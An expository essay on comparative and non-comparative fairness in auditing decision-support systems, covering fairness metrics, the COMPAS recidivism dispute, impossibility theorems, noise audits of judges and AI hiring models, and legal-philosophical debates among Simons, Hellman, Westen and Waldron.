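# Comparative and non-comparative fairness in auditing decision-support systems

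## Two questions an auditor can ask

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends to help someone make decisions about people. Banks consult such systems before they lend, and judges before they set bail. An auditor examines the system's outcomes and judges whether they are fair. Suppose a bank follows its scoring software's advice and refuses a woman a loan. She might complain that the bank approved another applicant with a similar salary, job and credit history. She might also complain that the bank should have approved her because she had cleared her debts and offered adequate collateral, which is all it requires.

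The woman's complaint that the bank treated the other applicant better depends on there being another applicant, but her complaint that she met the bank's conditions and was refused would stand even if nobody else had applied that year. The remedies also differ. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, describe a similar pair of applicants and note that the bank can cure the unequal treatment by granting both loans or by refusing both. If it refuses both, the applicants are treated equally, but the woman is still denied a loan whose conditions she met.

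An auditor can ask how a system treats two or more people or groups relative to each other, which is a question about comparative fairness. The auditor can also ask about non-comparative fairness, which is whether each person got the outcome they should have, regardless of what others got. Answering this second question requires a reference outcome for each person, drawn from a source such as a legal rule, an observed fact or an expert's judgement.

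The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished non-comparative from comparative justice in 1974, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes. He wrote that we can sometimes settle what a person is due independently of other people, and sometimes only by reference to her relations to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of dividing a pie. To know how large a slice John may claim, we usually have to know how many others have a claim too, but if someone has already promised him the whole pie, we need only know about the promise. The two kinds of justice can also conflict. If several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally and there are too few honours to go round, honouring some wrongs the rest by comparison, while honouring nobody gives every candidate less than they deserve.

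Some writers keep the word "fairness" for the comparative question and call the other one "justice". American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. Courts mostly use the equal protection clause to ask whether the state treated someone as well as it treated others, and the due process clause to ask whether it treated her as it should have.

### The measures in common use

Most of the technical literature proposes what to count, and a little notation covers nearly all of it. Let A be a person's group, Ŷ what the system gives or predicts, and Y the reference outcome. Ŷ and Y are 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the loan case, Ŷ = 1 means the system recommends approval, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay.

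**Statistical parity** holds when each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A bank that approves 60% of the men and 60% of the women who apply satisfies statistical parity. The formula does not include the actual outcome, Y, so the measure is easy to compute, but a lender can satisfy it while making bad decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a lender could pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other and still pass, as long as the percentages match. This can happen unintentionally because the lender has little data on one of the groups. A system that predicts repayment perfectly also fails statistical parity if the groups repay at different rates.

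**Equal opportunity** is the replacement that Hardt and his co-authors proposed. It looks only at people whose reference outcome is favourable:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The measure requires that if 80% of the men who would repay get a loan, 80% of the women who would repay get one too. It doesn't restrict how lenders treat people who would default, and a perfect predictor always passes it.

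The **false positive rate** covers the people whom equal opportunity leaves out. It is the share of truly negative people whom the system marks as positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

If 100 applicants would default and the bank approves 20 of them, the false positive rate is 20%. Among applicants who would repay, the share the bank rejects is the false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1). Equal opportunity requires this second rate to be the same across groups. When both rates are the same across groups, Hardt and his co-authors call this equalized odds.

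**Predictive parity** reverses the direction of the question. It starts from the prediction and asks how often it comes true:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Telukunta and Nadendla use "calibration" to mean that approved applicants repay their loans at the same rate in each group. If 90% of approved men repay, so do 90% of approved women. This condition is also called predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "calibration" for a related condition, in which people with any given score are equally likely to have the outcome whichever group they belong to. A score that is calibrated in her sense can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a threshold and treats everyone above it alike, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above the threshold.

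**Individual fairness** drops the groups and compares people in pairs. It comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who require that similar people receive similar outcomes:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how far apart two people are for the task at hand, M(x) gives person x's chances of each outcome, and D measures the gap between two sets of chances. If D is the statistical distance, two applicants who are 0.05 apart may differ by at most five percentage points in their chances of approval. Obtaining d is difficult. Dwork and her co-authors expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, and they count justifying its availability among the most challenging parts of their framework. A bank that refuses everybody passes under any choice of d, since it gives everyone the same chances.

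### The COMPAS dispute

These definitions drew public attention in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and does not use race. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

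| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share arrested again | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: not arrested again, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: arrested again, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value: scored medium or high, and arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

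ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher-risk. Northpointe answered with the bottom row, arguing that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity because Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate. Critics also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates persists at the higher cut-off they preferred.

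An auditor has to calculate the false positive rate over the people who were not arrested again, because only they can be hurt by a false alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly describes the rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait out of everyone predicted to have it. That definition would reverse ProPublica's finding, because 805 of the 2,174 higher-risk labels on Black defendants proved wrong (37%), compared with 349 of 854 on white defendants (41%).

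ProPublica's data also had an error, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces to how the reporters built their two-year data set. The error put the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1%, but a corrected count gives 36.2%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore unreliable as absolute figures. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the finding that started the dispute still holds. Each rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend or only among people who did, so the proportion of reoffenders hardly affects it.

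### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe and ProPublica were each correct about their own measure, and Chouldechova showed that this was no accident. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that come true, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. Out of every N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the wrong flags stand to the correct ones as (1 − PPV) stands to PPV. Rearranging gives her equation:

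FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are equal across two groups but the base rate p differs, FPR must differ too. The only exception is a label that is never wrong, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups, and COMPAS is far from that accurate. Suppose a tool's high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders in both. The false positive rate is then 45% in a group with a base rate of 51%, and 28% in a group with a base rate of 39%. This gap arises even without ill will or bad engineering.

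Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that express probabilities. Their three conditions are that in each group, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7, for example, turn out positive; that truly positive people have the same average score in each group; and that truly negative people also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

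If the scores are accurate in the first sense, each group's average score equals its base rate p. If the other two conditions also hold, positive people have the same average score g₁ in both groups, and negative people have the same average score g₀. Then g₁ × p + g₀ × (1 − p) = p must hold for both groups. When their base rates differ, this is possible only if g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires coming close to one of the two exceptions. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores arise, so it also applies to a panel of human judges who assign scores to defendants.

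Under the impossibility result, predictive parity and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Many scholars responded by arguing over which measure matters morally. Others doubted that we can learn much about fairness from a conflict between statistics. Telukunta and Nadendla took the conflict as a reason to look beyond comparisons. They reasoned that if an auditor can find the same tool fair or unfair by choosing the measure, it may be better to ask a human auditor what outcome each person should have had and check the tool against those answers.

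The theorem gives this move less support than it may seem to, because it shows that some comparisons conflict with others, not that comparison is the wrong idea. Changing the reference outcome doesn't by itself remove the conflict. A tool that gives every person exactly the reference outcome avoids it by predicting that outcome perfectly, but Chouldechova's equation still constrains the error rates of any tool that gets some people wrong, whether Y stands for a new arrest or an expert's opinion. The move does let the auditor say that the bank wronged this applicant without first settling whose error rates should match.

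### Three kinds of audit

Telukunta and Nadendla classify statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity and individual fairness as comparative, and in one sense they are, since each ultimately compares one person or group with another. But they require very different evidence, and that matters more to an auditor than what they have in common.

Statistical parity and individual fairness call for an *outcome comparison*, in which the auditor compares what people received without needing a view on what they should have received. Approval rates by group are enough to check statistical parity. Individual fairness also requires a measure of how similar people are. Choosing that measure involves a substantial judgement about people, but not about who should be approved.

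Equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false positive rates require an *error-rate comparison*. Each group's figure is based on departures from a reference outcome, and the figures are then compared between groups. Kleinberg and his co-authors describe this as conditioning on the "correct" answer for each person (their quotation marks). ProPublica could not have calculated its 45% and 23% from the scores alone. It also needed the court records, and it had to decide that a new arrest would count as reoffending. An auditor who distrusts reference outcomes therefore cannot avoid them by choosing one of these measures.

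A *direct check* compares each person's outcome only with that person's reference outcome, so it needs no group labels or second applicant. For the woman the bank refused, the auditor would need her file, the bank's conditions, and some assurance that those are the right conditions to hold the bank to.

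## The case that fairness is always a comparison

Suppose an auditor checks the woman's refused loan application against the bank's own conditions and concludes that the bank should have approved it. The bank made a mistake, but people disagree about whether it also treated her unfairly. On one view, it was unfair to her only if it treated somebody else better without good reason. Otherwise, the mistake is merely a failure of accuracy.

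Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, defend this view from within learning theory, the mathematics of how programs learn from data. They imagine a student whose preferred university rejects her. She goes to a similar university and graduates with distinction a couple of years later. Her degree doesn't settle whether the first university was unfair to her or just wrong about her potential, since any university that selects on school grades will misjudge some applicants. But suppose a friend from the same school got into the first university with lower grades and test scores. Ben-David and colleagues think this supports a claim of unfairness better than her later success does, although it changes nothing in her own application.

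The comparative view is attractive partly because it keeps fairness separate from accuracy. If treating a person unfairly just meant getting her case wrong, an auditor who had counted a system's errors would have nothing more to ask about fairness. Anyone who replies that only some errors are unfair has to explain which ones, and many natural answers, such as errors that fall mostly on one group, depend on comparisons with other people.

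### Proof from a handful of cases

Ben-David and colleagues state the idea as conditions that any fairness measure must meet. Let f be the decision rule, which assigns a decision to each possible file x, and let P describe which files come up and their true outcomes. A fairness measure N takes both and returns N(P, f) = 0 for "fair" or 1 for "unfair".

The first requirement is that if only one kind of file ever comes up, N(P, f) = 0 no matter what f does. Accuracy doesn't meet this requirement. If every applicant has the same file and would repay, a bank that refuses them all is wrong every time, but it has treated them all the same. N(P, f) must also depend only on how f decides the files that do come up.

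They add that a measure counts as *individual* only if a few cases are enough to prove a violation. Whenever N(P, f) = 1, there must be a set K of at most k cases, with k fixed in advance, such that N(P′, f′) = 1 for every P′ that includes those cases and every f′ that decides them as f did. Once the student has shown a violation with her own file and her friend's, no facts about the other applicants can change the verdict back to "fair".

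K always contains at least two cases. Suppose one case were enough, and consider a P′ in which every case is of that kind. The evidence condition would then give "unfair" and the first condition would give "fair", which is a contradiction.

Ben-David and colleagues' last requirement is that the evidence should show who was mistreated. These must be some, but not all, of the people in K, because somebody in the set has to be better off. They have lawsuits in mind, where a plaintiff must show harm to herself. They sort the common measures as follows, and add one of their own, convexity.

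| Measure | Cases needed to prove a violation | Uses true outcomes? | Distinguishes better from worse treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | 2 | No | No |
| Merit order | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity, with d features | at most d + 2 | No | Yes |
| Statistical parity | no fixed number | No | No |
| Equal opportunity | no fixed number | Yes | Yes |

Individual fairness fits the framework easily, because two similar applicants with very different chances of approval are enough to show a violation. The definition doesn't identify which applicant has the complaint, since Dwork and her co-authors object to the difference itself. An auditor can fix this by adding the assumption that approval is better than refusal. Yes-or-no decisions are a harder problem. If a bank approves everyone with a credit score of 620 or more, applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical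 but get opposite answers. When files vary continuously, only a rule that approves everyone or refuses everyone avoids this. Dwork and her co-authors avoid the problem by comparing chances of approval instead of decisions.

Merit order is the principle that a less qualified person should not do better than a more qualified one. Comparing the student with her friend is enough to prove a violation, and the student is the one mistreated. (The paper's formula, unlike its verbal definition, also counts ties as violations, which would make it unfair to admit two applicants of unequal merit.) To apply merit order, the auditor needs a ranking. Ben-David and colleagues find it natural to rank people by their probability of a good outcome, which again requires knowledge of true outcomes. Still, a ranking requires less knowledge than a reference outcome does, because an auditor can know that the student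 was better qualified than her friend without knowing whether the university should have admitted either of them.

Under convexity, anyone whose file lies between the files of accepted people should be accepted too. If a university looks only at grades and test scores, a rejected applicant can prove a violation by pointing to at most three admitted applicants whose results surround hers. Convexity suits cases where more of each feature is always better, and it requires no similarity measure or true outcomes.

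Statistical parity and equal opportunity also compare people, but only as groups. If a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 59 of 100 women, it violates strict parity, and approving one more woman would restore it. No small set of cases proves a violation by itself, so a woman the bank refused can't use the gap to show that her own refusal was unfair. Ben-David and colleagues suggest calculating how likely a member of each group is to have evidence of her own mistreatment, then comparing those figures across groups. This gives the auditor a finding about groups that still takes individuals into account.

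Their framework also reveals a drawback of comparative fairness. Suppose a hundred applicants are alike in every relevant way, and the bank accepts one and refuses 99. Each of the 99 can prove mistreatment by pointing to the accepted applicant. The smallest change that would make the decisions fair is to refuse her as well, which leaves one person worse off and nobody better off. Ben-David and colleagues work through a similar case and acknowledge that the original decisions were better for welfare. This is called levelling down, and a purely comparative standard gives no reason to reject it.

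### Discrimination as an unjustified distinction

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons reaches a similar position in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* (2016), a reply to Deborah Hellman, who thinks that discrimination can be either a comparative or a non-comparative wrong. Simons argues that wrongful discrimination means, by definition, drawing unjustified distinctions between people, so a complaint of discrimination requires a comparison with someone else.

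Simons argues that even the claim that universities should ignore race rests on a comparison. This looks like the obvious counterexample, because it seems an applicant could know that a university had violated the principle without looking at anyone else's application. But as Simons describes the complaint, a white applicant objects that the university rejected him and admitted a minority applicant with the same qualifications. "Take away that disadvantage and the complaint evaporates", he writes. Simons is interpreting the opponents of racial preferences, not agreeing with them. Some of them say they want universities to treat people as individuals. He finds a comparison in that too, because they object to being treated the same as everyone else in their category.

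Simons then tests his view on a policy that gives no group a lasting disadvantage. Suppose the American tax authority makes Black people file by April 1 and white people by April 15, and swaps the dates every year. Most people would still object. Simons concedes that their objection may reflect a non-comparative right not to have officials use race at all, but he attributes it mainly to America's racial history and a concern about inequality.

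His argument is weakest here. Earlier he asked whether the complaint depends on somebody else doing better, but now he asks whether the reason behind the rule concerns equality. Almost any objection to racial classification would count as comparative on that looser test. An auditor could condemn the filing dates just by reading the rule, without finding anyone who had fared worse than others.

Simons limits his claim to discrimination and accepts that there are other wrongs. A dictator who makes everyone, himself included, stand still for an hour a day wrongs each person, regardless of how he treats the others. If he makes only some people do it, he commits a second wrong, discrimination.

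Simons also has a partial answer to levelling down. The American Equal Pay Act and Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbid employers to comply by cutting anyone's wages, so a comparative right can come with a ban on levelling down. But Congress had to write that ban into the statutes, because the comparison alone doesn't supply it.

### Finding inconsistency without knowing the right answer

Comparison has a large practical advantage when nobody can reliably say what the correct outcome is. An auditor can't look up how many years a bank robber should serve, but she can give the same file to fifty judges and see whether they agree. This is called a noise audit, where "noise" means unwanted variation in judgments that should match.

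Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book *Noise*, compare it to looking at a shooting target from behind. The holes are visible and the bull's-eye isn't. You can see how widely the shots scatter, but you can't tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place. The arithmetic works the same way. If judges give sentences s₁, s₂, …, sₙ in one case, with average s̄, and the correct sentence is t, then

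average of (sᵢ − t)² = (s̄ − t)² + average of (sᵢ − s̄)²

The left side is the judges' total error. The first term on the right is their shared bias, which nobody can calculate without t. The last term is the noise, and t doesn't appear in it. Since the bias term can't be negative, the total error is at least as large as the noise.

In 1974 the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran such an experiment on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports that fifty judges received the same presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and covered the kinds of cases the courts ordinarily hear. No judge received a case he had sentenced himself.

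In the case with the longest sentences, from a category covering extortion and racketeering, the judges' sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more, and twelve gave eight years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. Even without the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case, that disagreement remained in 12 cases.

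Very few of the judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient, so adjusting each judge's sentences up or down by a fixed amount would not have helped much. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, found a similar pattern when they gave federal judges across the country 16 short hypothetical cases. Among the 208 judges they analysed, the facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison time and the judge's general severity explained 21%. Another 23% came from judges giving different weight to the same facts, such as whether the crime was fraud or bank robbery.

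Partridge and Eldridge thought that judges might take less care with hypothetical sentences than with real ones, which would exaggerate the disagreement. But real defendants' reports come from different probation officers, which adds variation that the experiment removed by using identical reports. They concluded that the experiment approximated the courtroom reasonably well. Records of actual sentences avoid the artificiality, but the judges did not decide identical cases. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 301,326 defendants sentenced between 2016 and 2020. In half of the courthouses, the judges' median sentences differed by 16 months or more, but some of that gap may come from differences between the defendants.

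If the extortion case has one correct sentence, at least one of the judges who gave three and twenty years was off by eight and a half years or more. But the law often allows a range of sentences. Simons describes a judge who may give anything from five to ten years and who sentences two people with identical roles in the same crime, one to five years and the other to ten. Both sentences are lawful, so checking each against the law would find nothing wrong, and the problem shows up only when they are compared. I think this is the best argument for the comparative view, because a more reliable reference outcome wouldn't reveal the problem.

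The comparison has to be between actual sentences, though, not between chances. If a court assigns judges by lottery, two identical defendants start with the same chance of a harsh sentence, which satisfies individual fairness as Dwork and her co-authors define it. Partridge and Eldridge use a stricter principle, that a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge the defendant gets.

Many current AI systems can give different answers to the same input, although software once looked like a way to eliminate noise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein put "No Noise" in the subtitle of *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), and a deterministic program does eliminate this kind of noise. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues had four AI models score 572 CVs seven times each, with no record of which candidates were good. They built shortlists of five from each CV's average score and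 counted how many of those CVs dropped out in a typical single run. The figure was 18% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for its GPT-6 Luna.

A third model, Laya, gave identical scores every time and so passed the noise check. But when the researchers added a name or a line about the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, between 12% and 24% of Laya's shortlisted CVs fell out of the top five. The figures were broadly similar across groups, so much of the effect may come from adding any such detail. This test was also a comparison, between two versions of the same CV, and again needed no reference outcome.

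Such comparisons can also reveal differences that group averages hide. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite consumers' financial complaints in the styles of different kinds of people, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each version should get. The rates at which groups won money differed by at most half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed the facts, but the disagreement persisted among rewrites that two separate AI checkers had cleared.

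### Whether the dispute is only about a word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether non-comparative complaints belong under "fairness" or "justice" as a matter of terminology, less important than the complaints themselves. Defenders of the comparative view partly support this. Ben-David and colleagues say they use "fairness" more narrowly than many other writers, and describe the correctness of a single decision as a question of non-comparative justice. Simons thinks the dictator wrongs his subjects. Neither denies that the bank can wrong the woman by misjudging her alone.

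The label still affects what an auditor does. Suppose a bank's software refuses all 200 of its applicants, 120 of whom met the bank's conditions. Every group has the same approval rate, similar people get similar outcomes, no applicant does better than a more qualified one, and running the software again changes nothing. Under Ben-David and colleagues' framework, nobody counts as a victim, because the evidence must include someone who was treated better. An accuracy check would show that the software is right only 40% of the time.

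So an auditor who treats uniform error as an accuracy problem can detect it just as well, provided that she checks accuracy. But she may well not check it. The noise audit is attractive because it needs no reference outcomes, and she can't calculate accuracy without them. She also may not have been asked to check it. Ul Haq and colleagues note that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor hired only to look for bias has little reason to report that a tool is equally bad for everyone.

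Accuracy is also usually an average, so it treats a wrongly refused applicant as part of an error rate. A bank may reasonably decide that 95% accuracy is good enough and that reaching 97% would cost too much. But that is a poor answer to someone in the remaining 5% who asks why the bank refused her when she met its conditions. An overall accuracy figure leaves out her complaint. The auditor can include it by reporting individual errors as wrongs to particular people, under whatever heading.

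A defender of the comparative view could try to count uniform error as unfair by widening the comparison. Simons's definition covers how others *would have been* treated as well as how they were, and the woman could point to similar customers whom other banks approved. But then the fairness of her own bank's decision would depend on what its competitors do. If they all bought the same software, she would lose her grounds for calling the decision unfair, even though she would be less likely than before to get a loan.

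## The case that fairness can be judged one person at a time

On the non-comparative view, the bank wronged the woman by refusing her when she met its conditions, whatever its competitors do. Joel Feinberg developed the general idea in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). He argued that unless someone is due a share of something being divided, her own rights or deserts determine what she is due, and learning about other people afterwards can't change that. A judge of many people should assess each one separately against the same standard.

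Judging fairness one person at a time often leads to equal treatment, but only as a by-product. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the right to demonstrate as an example in *The Substance of Equality* (1991). If every citizen may demonstrate peacefully, any two citizens have the same freedom, but each has it because she is a citizen. When police break up only Black citizens' demonstrations, the demonstrators may well complain of unequal treatment, but they wouldn't be satisfied if the police broke up white citizens' demonstrations too.

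### Wrongs that need no second person

Feinberg's clearest cases are unfair punishments and rewards, unfair grading of people's merits, and derogatory judgements. A court that jails an innocent man wrongs him, and jailing every other innocent defendant would not lessen that wrong. Waldron repeats a starker example from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The treatment is plainly unjust even though everyone receives it.

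Feinberg thought derogatory judgements were the most basic of the three. Falsely believing that an honest man is a thief seems unjust to him even before anyone acts on the belief. A high COMPAS score is also an unflattering judgement about a defendant, whether or not the judge releases him.

But it is harder to say when a risk score is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts software that recognises a phone's owner with software that predicts crime. The person holding the phone either is the owner or isn't. A score that gives a defendant a 70% chance of reoffending can be accurate even if he never reoffends, provided that seven in ten people with that score do. To say that the score misjudged him, he needs a standard other than the outcome, such as what a careful assessor would have concluded from his file.

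Feinberg's approach also has an uncomfortable consequence for punishment. Suppose two people commit the same crime and deserve the same sentence, but only one receives it. On a strictly non-comparative view, the court has failed to give the unpunished offender what she deserves but has done the punished offender no wrong, though many people would feel that he has a grievance.

Scarcity also limits how far fairness can be judged one person at a time. If an employer has five places on a shortlist and 12 candidates who meet every requirement, an auditor can't settle any one candidate's claim to a place from her file alone. An auditor can judge a loan application on its own, provided that the bank has enough money to lend to everyone who meets its conditions.

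### Whether "treat likes alike" adds anything

The legal scholar Peter Westen went further than Feinberg. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), he argued that the principle that likes should be treated alike has no content of its own. "Alike" has to mean alike in the respects that matter, because no two people are alike in every respect and everybody is alike in some respect. To know which respects matter, we need a standard for how people with certain features should be treated. Once we have that standard, we can apply it to each person directly.

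If the bank's standard is to approve anyone who has cleared her debts and offers adequate collateral, and the two loan applicants both qualify, it should approve both. Adding that they are alike only repeats that they both meet the standard. Without a standard, we don't know whether their similar salaries should count.

Westen developed the argument in a 1990 book, *Speaking of Equality*, which Waldron reviewed. One of Waldron's examples is a police department with a minimum height for recruits, which excludes more women than men. The department can say it treats everyone equally because it applies one rule to all, while its critics can say it treats women unequally because the rule affects them more. On Westen's analysis, they really disagree about whether police officers need to be tall, and arguing about the meaning of "equal treatment" won't settle that.

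The same reasoning applies to an auditor who finds that a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The bank can point out that its software applies the same formula to everyone. To decide whether the gap is unfair, the auditor has to ask whether the formula uses the right grounds for lending.

Westen also rejects the idea that we should presume equal treatment when in doubt. Waldron illustrates this with four children and a wrecked playroom. Three are clearly guilty, and their father sends them to bed without tea. The evidence about the fourth is mixed. Under a presumption of equality, the father would punish him too, but it is far from obvious that he should. The natural question is what the fourth child did, and the father can't learn that from having punished the other three.

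The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself, which nobody should have doubted. He thought we still need the idea because it tells us that treating people differently matters at all. This is a fair point about how complaints start, since an official who has to explain why one person got less than another may discover that she has no good reason.

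Waldron's reply is stronger because it concerns how we choose the standard in the first place. He uses the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, when Israel issued gas masks to its citizens but not to people living in the occupied territories, on the grounds that there weren't enough. Westen would tell us to stop arguing about equal protection and pick the right rule for distributing scarce masks. Waldron considers three:

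- Citizens come first.
- Rescue workers and medical staff come first.
- The people most vulnerable to an attack come first.

He argues that equality helps us choose among the rules. Everyone has an interest in rescue workers surviving, so the second rule benefits even people who get no mask. To defend the third, he supposes that people with a sealed room have a 10% chance of harm in an attack and people without one have a 50% chance. Giving the second group masks would lower their risk to about 10%, so everyone would have similar protection. The first rule offers non-citizens nothing. Its defenders can say they considered non-citizens' interests, but only in the sense that they looked at those interests and decided not to serve them.

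Waldron admits that equal concern doesn't decide between the second and third rules. He also accepts that one could restate the whole argument without the word "equality" by saying that every person is owed concern and respect. He sees little reason to avoid the word, since people have long used it to oppose the view that some human beings are worth less than others.

Waldron's reply is compatible with much of the non-comparative view. Suppose the government adopts the second rule and then fails to give a paramedic her mask. She can complain, without mentioning anyone else, that the rule entitled her to one. Equality was a reason for adopting the rule, but applying it to her requires only her job description.

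### The judge who may choose any sentence in a range

Simons gives an example that is harder for Westen to answer, in which a judge sentences one offender to five years and an identical offender to ten, both within the lawful range. If comparison added nothing once we had a standard, the offender with ten years would have no complaint.

A defender of Westen could say that we have left out the standard that people who play the same part in a crime should get the same sentence. That standard is reasonable, but nobody can apply it to one offender at a time. According to Waldron, Westen accepts that some principles are comparative, such as a rule that votes should carry weight in proportion to voters' rationality. He denies only that the word "equality" adds anything to them. His argument may give us reason to drop a confusing word, but an auditor checking the judge would still need both offenders'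 files.

Another response is to deny that the longer sentence is unjust. *Sentencing* (*Law and Philosophy*, 1982) concludes that a criminal isn't treated unjustly even if his sentence is much heavier only because of which judge he got. This is easier to accept when two judges are involved, since they may honestly disagree about how serious a crime is. It is harder to accept in Simons's example, where a single judge, who presumably has one view of how serious the crime was, gives one offender twice as long as the other.

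The non-comparative view can also explain the complaint if each offender deserves one exact sentence and the legal range merely reflects our ignorance of it, because then at least one of the two sentences is wrong by itself. But it is hard to believe that a burglar deserves precisely six years and four months. Simons allows that every sentence within a range may be consistent with what an offender deserves. If he is right about even some crimes, we can detect some injustices only by comparing sentences.

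### Two concepts of discrimination

Feinberg and Westen leave open the possibility that discrimination is comparative and other wrongs are not. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016), argues that even discrimination has a non-comparative form. She finds two ideas of discrimination in American equal protection law. A law discriminates wrongfully in the comparative sense when it fails to treat people as equals, and in what she calls the independent sense when it fails to treat a person as she is entitled to be treated.

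Hellman's main example of the independent idea is the principle that the state should not classify people by race. A judge who accepts this principle can condemn a university for considering an applicant's race, and does not need to ask how it treated anyone else. She is describing a strand of legal thinking, and admits that calling the wrong non-comparative is counterintuitive.

Simons replied that discrimination is comparative by definition. In *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016), Hellman objects that he can't win the dispute by defining the disputed word. She then separates three things people might mean when they call a complaint comparative.

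People who call a discrimination complaint comparative might mean its form. "I got less than he did" is comparative in form, unlike "I got less than I should have." Hellman agrees with Simons that people nearly always put discrimination complaints in the comparative form.

They might instead mean the ground of the wrong, which is what makes the treatment wrong. The ground is comparative if we have to know how somebody else was or would have been treated to tell whether this person was wronged. Hellman intends this sense. A rejected applicant may notice the university's use of race only because it admitted someone else, but on the independent view that admission isn't what makes the rejection wrong.

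People who call a right comparative might be referring to the value it serves, such as equality or freedom. Simons argues that a right to define one's own gender identity is comparative because its purpose is to prevent inequality. Hellman thinks this confuses the purpose of a right with the way we tell whether someone has violated it. By Simons's reasoning, a universal right to health care would become comparative as soon as somebody defended it as a way to reduce inequality.

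She supports the distinction with a sentencing example. Suppose the law requires exactly five years for an offence. An offender who gets seven can show that the judge was wrong by pointing to the rule. Legislators may have adopted the rule to stop judges from giving similar offenders very different sentences, or to reduce racial disparities. They may also have adopted it because they expected judges to reach the correct sentence more often with a rule. Whatever their reason, the check on the offender's sentence is the same.

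Here is how Hellman's three senses apply to some of the cases so far:

| Case | Usual form of the complaint | Ground of the wrong | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires five years and the judge gives seven | "I should have got five" | Non-comparative | Equality, or correct sentences |
| The law allows five to ten years, and identical offenders get five and ten | "He got five" | Comparative | Equality |
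| A university considers race in admissions | "You admitted someone no better qualified" | Disputed between Hellman and Simons | Freedom or equality |
| Black and white taxpayers have different filing dates, swapped each year | "You used my race to set my date" | Non-comparative, if using race is itself the wrong | Equality, in Simons's view |

Hellman's second sense is the most useful to an auditor because it determines which facts the auditor needs. If the ground is non-comparative, those facts are the person's file and the standard. The third sense matters to whoever writes the standard, and the first mostly reflects how people notice that something is wrong.

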